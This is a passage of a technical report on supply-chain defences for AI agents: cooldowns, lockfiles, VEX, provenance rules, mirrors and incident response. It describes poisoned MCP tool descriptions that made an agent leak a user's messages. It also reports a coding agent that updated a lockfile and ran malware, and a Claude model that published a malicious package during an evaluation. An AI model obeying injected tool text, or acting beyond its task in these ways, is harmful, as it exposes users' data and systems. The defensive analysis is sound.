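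Ranking by known exploitation prioritises flaws that attackers have already used. CISA's catalogue is the main public list of these flaws. CISA added the LiteLLM gateway flaw on 8 May 2026 and set a deadline of 11 May to fix it. In June the agency dropped fixed deadlines and told organisations to start with exploited flaws and with machines reachable from the internet.

Reports differ on whether the surge in CVEs has brought more attacks. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) found no rise in CISA's catalogue by July. VulnCheck describes the share of CVEs that are exploited, 1.4 per cent, as stable, but has added 1,363 flaws to its own exploited list this year. The same share of the 2025 total would be about 670. CISA's catalogue may be narrower than VulnCheck's, and some of the 1,363 may be older flaws. A stable share of a much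 larger total would mean more urgent fixes, whereas FIRST expects the load on teams patching live systems to stay steady, according to Help Net Security.

Known exploitation is a late signal, because somebody has to be attacked first. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere within the next 30 days. The estimates can change a great deal. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting mcp-remote package, versions &gt;=0.0.5 &lt;0.1.16* (2025) shows 0.28 per cent for the `mcp-remote` flaw, which put it in the middle of all CVEs. By 5 November 2026 the estimate was 77 per cent, higher than for 99.6 per cent of CVEs. A company could reasonably have dismissed the flaw at the first estimate, but it would have missed the increase unless it checked again.

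Predicted exploitation is not among NIST's criteria either, so a flaw with an estimated 77 per cent chance of exploitation can stay unenriched. The NVD status of the `mcp-remote` flaw also suggests that it is not in CISA's catalogue, since NIST has always given priority to flaws listed there. A company that ranked flaws only by CISA's catalogue would leave this one near the bottom, although it ranks near the top by both CVSS and EPSS.

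The time available for patching is uncertain. VulnCheck's median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An adviser at Recorded Future told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, that the average had dropped from 72 hours to 24. The two companies are almost certainly measuring different things, but both see attackers getting faster. CISA confirmed attacks on the gateway flaw at most 14 days after GitHub's advisory.

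### Reachability and VEX

A package can contain a vulnerable function that a program never calls. Reachability analysis looks for such cases by tracing which functions the program calls, directly and through its dependencies, and checking whether any of those calls reach the vulnerable one.

To exploit the LiteLLM gateway flaw, an attacker has to send a request to a running gateway, whose error handling then passes the attacker's text into a database query. The example agent uses litellm only as a library for calling models and starts no gateway. Its scanner would correctly report that litellm 1.82.6 is vulnerable, but an attacker could not reach the flaw, so the company could upgrade at its next ordinary release. A company that runs the gateway would have to upgrade at once or use the advisory's workaround, a setting that turns off the error logging involved.

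An automated tool needs to know which function to look for. Chang and Cox note that the Go language's vulnerability records include the affected functions. The Python record for the gateway flaw describes the path only in prose, so someone would have to translate it into a form the tool can search for.

Reachability is also less certain for agents than for ordinary programs. Python can load modules by names computed at run time, which a tool reading the source may miss. An agent with a shell can start any program in its container, including one that its framework never calls, and a prompt injection could cause it to do so. An "unreachable" finding for such an agent covers the framework's code but not other programs the model may run.

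Whoever does the analysis can publish the result in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which names a product and a vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. The maintainers of the example agent's framework could state that their product never starts the LiteLLM gateway, and every company using the framework could then hide the alarm without repeating the analysis.

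A VEX statement holds only for the product it names. GCVE's page on the `mcp-remote` flaw includes one from Red Hat, dated 11 July 2025, that gives Red Hat's own product the status "known not affected". A scanner that applied this statement to the company's npm copy of `mcp-remote` 0.1.15 would hide a critical flaw. The same would happen if the company started running the LiteLLM gateway but still relied on the framework maintainers' statement.

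### Malicious releases in the feeds

A CVE normally describes a flaw that an upgrade removes, so databases mostly record malicious releases separately. In OSV, entries from a public collection of malicious packages have IDs beginning with MAL, and some also appear in the Python advisory database. Some malicious releases do receive CVEs, such as CVE-2026-33634 for the Trivy compromise.

PYSEC-2026-2 lists one alias, MAL-2026-2144, and no CVE. It also has no severity score. These gaps have practical effects:

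- A scanner that reads only CVEs cannot find the malware. For litellm 1.82.8 it would today report the gateway flaw and CVE-2026-35029, and advise an upgrade. The company would follow the advice and leave its stolen credentials in use.
- A rule that shows only findings rated high or critical may hide the record, because there is no rating to compare.
- EPSS and CISA's catalogue both work by CVE number, so neither can move the finding up the queue.

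A company can avoid these problems by treating any match with a malware record as an emergency, whatever its score.

Aliases may be incomplete too. *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), sent to a security mailing list on 25 March, includes the PYSEC text and a link to GitHub's advisory, GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76. The PYSEC record does not list that number as an alias, so a scanner that merges records by alias alone could report the same attack twice, though this is less harmful than missing it.

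Malware records also arrive late. OSV's timestamp for PYSEC-2026-2 is 16:15 UTC on 24 March, about three hours after PyPI quarantined the releases. A scan of the example company's SBOM at 11:06, when it was generated, would have found nothing, but a scan of the same file at 16:30 would have found the malware. The company therefore needs to check every stored SBOM against the feeds again each day, including those for containers it has already deleted.

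Even when a match is correct, the advisory needs careful reading. PYSEC-2026-2 says the malicious code runs when a program imports any module from the package, but version 1.82.8 also had a startup hook that ran each time Python started, without any import. A company that had installed this version but never imported it might wrongly conclude from the advisory that it was safe. A reachability tool would also miss the danger, because no path in the company's code leads to the hook.

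OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) first listed version 0.0.1 of the squatted package `mcp-server-postgres` on 9 June 2026. Amazon's scanner added 0.0.2 on 12 June, and GitHub's data, added on 20 August, covers every version from the first onwards. An open range like this suits a package that was malicious from the start, because it also catches later uploads. For `litellm`, it would wrongly flag hundreds of legitimate releases. If npm ever gave the `mcp-server-postgres` name to a legitimate owner, every new version would also match until someone changed the record.

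Version matching works least well when an attacker changes the contents behind an existing label, as with the moved tags of `trivy-action`. A record listing such a tag would also match builds that used it before the attack, unless the scanner had the commit hash or build date.

The feeds have no entries for some kinds of poisoned components. OpenSSF's list includes collections for npm, PyPI and GitHub Actions, but none for a skill registry. An MCP server published as an npm package can have an ordinary record, as `mcp-server-postgres` does, but a remote server has no package or version for a customer to look up. The feeds also leave out code that an assistant writes for a single task, and Help Net Security points out that such code can contain flaws that no registry records.

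A researcher who found a hidden instruction in the holiday server's tool description could publish the server's address, the dates and a hash of the text. A scanner that compares names and versions could not use them, so someone at the example company would have to read the warning and search the saved tool lists for the hash.

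## Which controls would have stopped the known attacks

A control can keep a malicious component out, stop it from doing harm once installed, or reduce what the attacker gains. No single control would have worked against every attack described so far, because the attackers got in by different routes and their malicious versions stayed available for between eight minutes and several months.

### Lockfiles, hashes and digests

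PyPI counts a list of versions as a lockfile only if it includes hashes, so the output of `pip freeze` doesn't qualify. With `--require-hashes`, pip rejects any file whose hash differs from the recorded one. Few people would write such a list by hand. Willison (2026) ran `pip lock` on two packages and got a 519-line file.

A company with a hashed lockfile made on 23 March 2026 would have reinstalled the same clean version of litellm throughout the next day's attack. A lockfile would have worked equally well against LiteLLM's malicious October release and against agent-framework.

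A lockfile's protection ends when someone updates it. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a project that had locked its dependencies, including LiteLLM. During the March attack, an AI coding agent decided to update the lockfile, which downloaded and ran the malware. The project was an experiment outside the company's monitoring, and people noticed the attack only because the machine was under unusual load.

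A lockfile also can't help if the first version it records is malicious, because a matching hash only shows that the file hasn't changed since then. `postmark-mcp` was harmless for two days, so anyone who first installed it after 17 September 2025 would have locked in the version that copied their email. The squatted `mcp-server-postgres` never had a clean version to lock.

Pinning to an image digest or commit hash protected most users who did it when attackers moved Trivy's tags, except in pipelines whose pinned `trivy-action` fetched `setup-trivy` by tag. But a Dockerfile that uses a digest to pin one of the old Debian images with the xz backdoor will keep the backdoor until someone changes the digest.

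### Cooldown arithmetic

A cooldown blocks any version released less than a set time ago. The exposure window is the time between a malicious version's release and its removal. A user with a cooldown can install the malware only if the window is longer than the cooldown, and only for the difference between the two.

| Attack | Exposure window | Left after a one-day wait | Left after a seven-day wait |
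|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | 31 and about 8 minutes | None | None |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 44 minutes | None | None |
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | None | None |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | None | None |
| Postman's packages | About 5 to 11 hours | None | None |
| `postmark-mcp` | About 8 days | About 7 days | About 1 day |
| Copied Paperclip skills | 22 days | 21 days | 15 days |
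| PromptMink campaign | About 7 months | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The `postmark-mcp` row uses the date of Koi's report, about eight days after the malicious version appeared. If the example company had used that package with a seven-day cooldown, its container would have run a clean version until 24 September and then fetched the malicious one. The cooldown would have cut the leak from eight days to about one if the company removed the package as soon as it read the report.

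Waiting a week before installing newly published packages would have made almost no difference against PromptMink. The attackers' bait packages contained no malware, and one had been available for at least four weeks when a commit added it to a trading agent in February 2026.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, measured the effect of cooldowns on 12 documented incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. Ten incidents were on npm and two on PyPI. Together they involved 41 malicious releases between 2018 and 2026, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them and a seven-day cooldown 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. A three-day cooldown would also have kept out 40, since the longest known time online was 2.5 days.

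An earlier review was less favorable to cooldowns. The engineer William Woodruff, who argued for them in November 2025, found that eight of ten well-known attacks had windows shorter than a week. His ten included the xz backdoor, which attackers intended to last. Both samples include only detected attacks, so they overstate how well cooldowns work against attacks in general, but they are good evidence about hijacked popular packages.

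A poisoned extension for the code editor VS Code was online for only about 18 minutes in May 2026, but the SANS Internet Storm Center reports that the resulting break-in compromised about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. VS Code has since introduced a two-hour delay on automatic extension updates, which would cover a window of that length. Manual updates and new installations are not delayed.

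Cooldowns don't work when attackers change what an existing tag points to. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* separates the Trivy attack from the LiteLLM attack for this reason. A pipeline that named a `trivy-action` tag fetched the malicious code without any version change to delay. Even a tool that checked the code's age might have let it through, because Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, judges an Action's age by the date of the tagged commit, and Trivy's attackers had copied commit dates from years earlier.

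### Settings in pip, uv and npm

Support for cooldowns spread quickly after September 2025. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, counts at least fourteen names for the setting. The table shows the names used by pip, npm and uv, a newer Python installer.

| Tool | Setting | Relative delays since | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to`, for example `P3D` for three days | Version 26.1, April 2026 | `P0D` lifts the delay for one command |
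| uv | `exclude-newer`, for example `"1 week"` | Version 0.9.17, December 2025 | `exclude-newer-package` |
| npm | `min-release-age` | Version 11.10.0, February 2026 | `min-release-age-exclude`, from 11.17.0 |

PyPI recommends putting the setting in the machine's global configuration so it applies to every installation. The example company would need it on the build machine and in the Dockerfile as well as on the developers' laptops. The container fetches its email server through `npx`, which presumably follows npm's setting, but the company should test that before relying on it.

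pnpm, an alternative to npm, has had a one-day cooldown by default since version 11, but Santos-Grueiro points out that it installs a younger version if none is old enough. The default would therefore let through a newly registered malicious package, which has only young versions. Setting the delay explicitly removes this fallback in current releases.

Mistakes can also disable a cooldown silently. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found one repository whose maintainers had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so Dependabot ignored the line and applied no delay. In the ten months to April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 popular repositories in the study (about 9 per cent) adopted a cooldown. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days.

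Maintainers who use Dependabot no longer have to turn on a cooldown themselves. Since 14 July 2026, it has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). This delay doesn't cover a developer or an agent that runs `pip install` directly, as the example company's nightly build does.

Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes a company-wide rollout of a one-week delay on installing new package releases. Semgrep had to exempt its internal packages, so that engineers would not wait a week for each other's work, and one outside registry that supplied no upload times. Developers can add their own exceptions. The author found little friction, but this is one company's account, and Semgrep sells code scanning products, including a tool for imposing such delays.

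### The objection that nobody would detect attacks

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait before installing new releases depend on other people getting hacked first. The objection is that if everybody waited seven days, the malware would go unnoticed for a week and then reach everyone at once.

Woodruff replied that those who find malware are mostly security companies with a financial reason to look for it early, and that some users will always install new versions immediately. Brockmeier (2026) reports both sides in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*.

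The known cases partly support each of them. An engineer traced the March LiteLLM attack because a bug in the malware had frozen his computer, and PyPI received 13 reports from users. If those users had been waiting to install new releases, the bug would not have revealed the malware on their machines. Security companies might have found it anyway, but nobody can say how quickly. Three security companies caught the malicious versions of agent-framework, although probably few people had installed them.

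Scanners run new packages early, so a new release gets some examination even if no ordinary user installs it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had published a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fifteen real systems ran it within an hour, including a security company's malware scanner (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic Incident*).

But attackers can hide from scanners, as the startup-hook campaign that Island found on PyPI did. GitHub also concedes in *The case for a cooldown* that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. If cooldowns become universal, attackers will have more reason to hide from scanners and keep their backdoors dormant. Waiting is clearly worthwhile for a single company today, but it is less certain how well it would work if everyone did it.

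Paterson proposes an upload queue instead. The registry would notify the maintainers of each release and hold it for a few days before distributing it, so that anyone could scan it first. A maintainer who hadn't made the release would then know that someone had stolen a credential. Debian already holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing distribution. Woodruff agrees that queues would be better but doubts that registries can easily withdraw instant publication now that developers expect it.

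### Delayed security fixes

A cooldown that helps keep out malware also delays security fixes. GitHub published its advisory for LiteLLM's gateway flaw on 24 April 2026, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 8 May. If the fix was available when the advisory appeared, a company with a seven-day cooldown would have installed it on 1 May, a week before CISA listed the flaw. But attacks may have begun before the listing, and some estimates now put the average time to exploitation at a day.

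The usual answer is to exempt security fixes from the cooldown. Dependabot proposes them immediately. pip's setting has no such exemption, so the company has to notice the advisory and lift the delay by hand for the fixed version. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the delay automatically when the installed version has an advisory against it.

If security fixes are exempt, attackers could disguise a malicious release as one. Readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that anybody can request a CVE, although one replied that a CVE draws attention that an attacker would rather avoid. An exemption should therefore name one exact version. Santos-Grueiro found 290 repositories that had exempted whole packages from a different check in pnpm. Anyone who exempted the whole JavaScript library axios to accept the maintainers' version 0.30.3 also accepted the attacker's 0.30.4.

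If security fixes are exempt, a cooldown mainly delays new features and ordinary bug fixes, and waiting a week for those does little harm. The company does need a person or a scanner to read the advisories.

### Publishing without stored tokens

Trusted publishing replaces a project's stored token with a short-lived one for each release. It would probably have prevented the March attack on LiteLLM, in which the attackers used a stored PyPI token. But it would have worked only if Trivy ran outside the publishing job, because malware in that job could have requested a short-lived token itself.

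Projects gain most if they also refuse uploads made with tokens, a setting that npm and the Rust registry crates.io offer. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, it would have blocked the 20 malicious releases that attackers published with a stolen token alone, but none of the 21 they published from a maintainer's own account. Postman's 17 infected packages are the clearest case for the setting, since Postman had used it elsewhere but left it off for those packages.

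LiteLLM had adopted trusted publishing by October, but an attacker still published through its genuine pipeline that month. Santos-Grueiro's review of npm malware advisories found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, which offers a rival to LiteLLM, therefore goes too far in claiming that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely".

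PyPI recommends that each release also wait for a review from a maintainer's GitHub account, which makes a takeover harder. Such a review failed at LiteLLM because the attacker could act as two engineers. Hardware keys for logging in, which PyPI also recommends, would not have helped either, because the attacker used tokens already issued to those engineers.

### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source repository and build process that produced a package. An installer can use it to detect a release published by an unusual route. Since November 2025, pnpm has offered an optional rule that blocks any version with weaker provenance evidence than an earlier version had.

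Santos-Grueiro applied the rule to the 41 malicious releases, and it flagged 17, all in packages whose earlier releases already carried evidence. It flagged none of the March releases of LiteLLM or telnyx, because neither project had published attestations before. LiteLLM started publishing them after the attack, but if its users had then turned on such a rule, it would have flagged dozens of legitimate releases.

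Attackers could have evaded the rule in most of the cases it caught, because it checks that evidence exists but not which repository the evidence names. For 13 of the 17 flagged releases, the attacker could have built the package in their own repository and attached a valid attestation from there. For two more, the attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could have replaced the project's trusted publisher. A stricter rule that accepts evidence only from the project's registered repository would prevent the first, easier method, but an attacker who controls the maintainer's account could still change the registration.

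If the attacker controls the genuine pipeline, as in LiteLLM's October release, the attestation is truthful and useless.

The rule also blocks legitimate releases. With it switched on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. One security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of those failures. The failure rate was 7.6 per cent for recently updated packages.

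Combined with a one-day cooldown, the rule would have stopped all 41 releases. The cooldown alone would have stopped 36, and the rule flagged the five that stayed available for more than a day. The result for those five is less certain because they belong to two incidents in which Santos-Grueiro had to infer that the malicious versions lacked attestations. For most users, the cooldown provides nearly all the protection and breaks less.

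### Mirrors and approved lists

An internal mirror is a company's own copy of a registry, from which its machines install everything. If the mirror serves only approved versions, someone has to approve a malicious release before those machines can install it. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommended this after the agent-framework attack, according to Help Net Security.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies, recommends that organisations keep an allow list of tools and versions and regularly verify that they are secure. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises companies to run MCP servers locally where possible, list them in an internal registry and apply their strictest code review to them.

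How much a mirror helps depends on how packages are reviewed before they enter it. Even a cursory review would have taken longer than the exposure windows of LiteLLM and agent-framework, so the delay alone would have stopped both attacks. The malicious change to `postmark-mcp` was a single added line, which is easy to spot when comparing two versions but easy to miss when reading the whole program. PromptMink's bait packages would have looked fine on their own, so the reviewer would have had to examine their dependencies too.

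A mirror that automatically copies new releases adds no approval step, though it may still help show later who downloaded what. If the mirror is exempt from a cooldown, new public releases can also bypass the delay. Semgrep's rollout exempts its private registry, and Semgrep warns against copying this if the registry also mirrors public packages.

Agents can bypass a mirror. GitGuardian notes that a coding agent may pull packages from a public index even where a company normally uses its own index. The test agents described earlier followed instructions in a project's documentation to install from untrusted registries. The company has to block public registries at the network level, because an instruction in the agent's prompt isn't enough.

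### Pinned tool descriptions

The NSA cites a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server gave a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use, and the agent then handed over the user's messages. A client that stored the descriptions the user approved and refused to pass changed ones to the model would have blocked the switch.

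Pinning a tool's description doesn't help if the description was already malicious when the user approved it, and it doesn't cover instructions in the tool's responses. `postmark-mcp` never changed its description, and none of the documented thefts in the earlier sections depended on a description that changed after approval, so the evidence for pinning comes from laboratory work.

The Australian guidance recommends that organisations write tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. A company could go further and write its own descriptions for its few approved tools, replacing the server's. The model would then never read the server's descriptions, though it would still read the tools' results.

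### Least privilege and blocked outbound traffic

Least privilege means giving each part only the access it needs. The NSA recommends sandboxing each tool with the operating system's security features and denying MCP servers access to files and internal networks they don't use. In the example agent, litellm needs the model key but not the mailbox token. If the company moved the email server and its token into a separate container, malicious code in litellm could not read the token, but it could still make the agent send mail.

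Shorter-lived credentials reduce the loss further. Paulsen advises letting them expire within an hour. In October the attacker was testing stolen Amazon keys about four and a half hours after the malicious LiteLLM release appeared. Hour-long keys stolen at the start would have expired by then. But the agent-framework malware tried to request fresh tokens from the cloud service, and expiry doesn't help while the malware is running on a machine that is allowed to request them.

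Least privilege would not have helped against `postmark-mcp`, because the server needed access to the very emails it stole.

Blocking outbound traffic except to approved addresses can stop malware from sending stolen data out. The NSA suggests a filtering proxy that permits specific addresses and access methods. If the company builds the email server into the image instead of fetching it at every start, the example agent needs to reach only the model provider, the mail service and the holiday server. With only those three allowed, the proxy would have blocked the March malware from reaching `models.litellm.cloud` and the agent-framework malware from sending its data to `webhook.site`.

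Paulsen's claim that a compromised package would then have "nowhere to send" what it steals is too optimistic for build pipelines, which usually need GitHub. The malware in Trivy used GitHub as a fallback, and the worm that infected Postman's packages published stolen data there. Even in the agent's container, stolen data can leave through an approved channel. `postmark-mcp` sent its copies of emails through Postmark, and a poisoned tool description can make the model email data to a stranger.

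### Controls against cases

In this table, "stops" means a user who had the control in place before the attack would have avoided the harm. "Limits" means the control would have protected some users or reduced the damage. The last column covers the laboratory attack, in which the poisoned text was on a remote server. All the controls are up to the user except publishing without tokens, which is up to the maintainer.

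| Control | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | agent-framework | postmark-mcp | Trivy Action tags | Paperclip skills | PromptMink | Poisoned tool description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile hash, digest or commit hash | Stops | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect |
| Seven-day cooldown | Stops | Stops | Stops | Limits | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect |
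| Publishing without stored tokens | Stops | No effect | Unknown | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rule against weaker provenance | No effect | No effect | Unknown | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Mirror or list of reviewed versions | Stops | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Pinned tool descriptions | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits |
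| Least privilege | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect |

Two entries are unknown because nobody has established how the attacker obtained publishing rights to agent-framework. The cooldown entry for the Paperclip skills assumes an installer that supports cooldowns. The skill format also has no field for a hash, so the company would have to record one itself.

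The controls in the first two rows take little effort and cover the three package attacks, so a company with limited time should start with them. No control in the table is sure to stop `postmark-mcp`. The simplest precaution was to get the server from Postmark's own repository.

### After a malicious installation

Suppose the example company learns on the afternoon of 24 March that litellm 1.82.8 was malicious. It should work in roughly this order:

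1. Stop the affected containers and isolate the build machine before anyone runs Python or pip there, since each start of Python would run the malware again.
2. Search the stored SBOMs for the malicious version, including those of containers that no longer exist, and add developers' laptops and build machines, which an SBOM of the finished image leaves out.
3. List every secret that the malware could have read on those machines. After the agent-framework attack, OX advised treating all of them as stolen, whether or not there was evidence of theft.
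4. Revoke all of them, and only then issue replacements.
5. Rebuild from a clean base image with a version known to be safe, and give the new containers the new keys.

The agent stops answering customers between the fourth and fifth steps, which tempts companies to replace credentials one at a time. Aqua did this before the Trivy attack and may have exposed its new secrets to the attacker. For a small company, avoiding that risk is worth a few hours without the agent.

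Revocation also needs testing, and the reliable way is to try each old credential and confirm that the service refuses it. Cline and LiteLLM each tried to cancel a leaked credential but left it working, and both later had an unauthorised release. Tokens that a cloud service has already issued need to be dealt with separately, as they did after the agent-framework attack.

Rebuilding is safer than cleaning because uninstalling a package can leave startup hooks behind, and an attacker may have changed the agent's settings or system prompt. The example company should restore the agent's prompt, settings, skills and stored memories from copies made before the attack, since copies from the infected container could bring back the attacker's changes.

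A cooldown can block the only safe release if that release is a few hours old. PyPI advises lifting the delay for that exact version. This wasn't necessary after the agent-framework attack, because the last clean release, 1.26.0, was older than the malicious ones.

If the attacker planted instructions instead of code, there may be no infected file. The company then has to check the agent's logged tool lists and calls to see what it sent and to whom. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, and the Australian guidance advises keeping agents from writing to their own logs. That guidance also tells organisations to test their response procedure in advance. One useful test would be to pick a package at random, pretend yesterday's version was malicious, and time how long it takes to name every machine that ran it and every key it could access.
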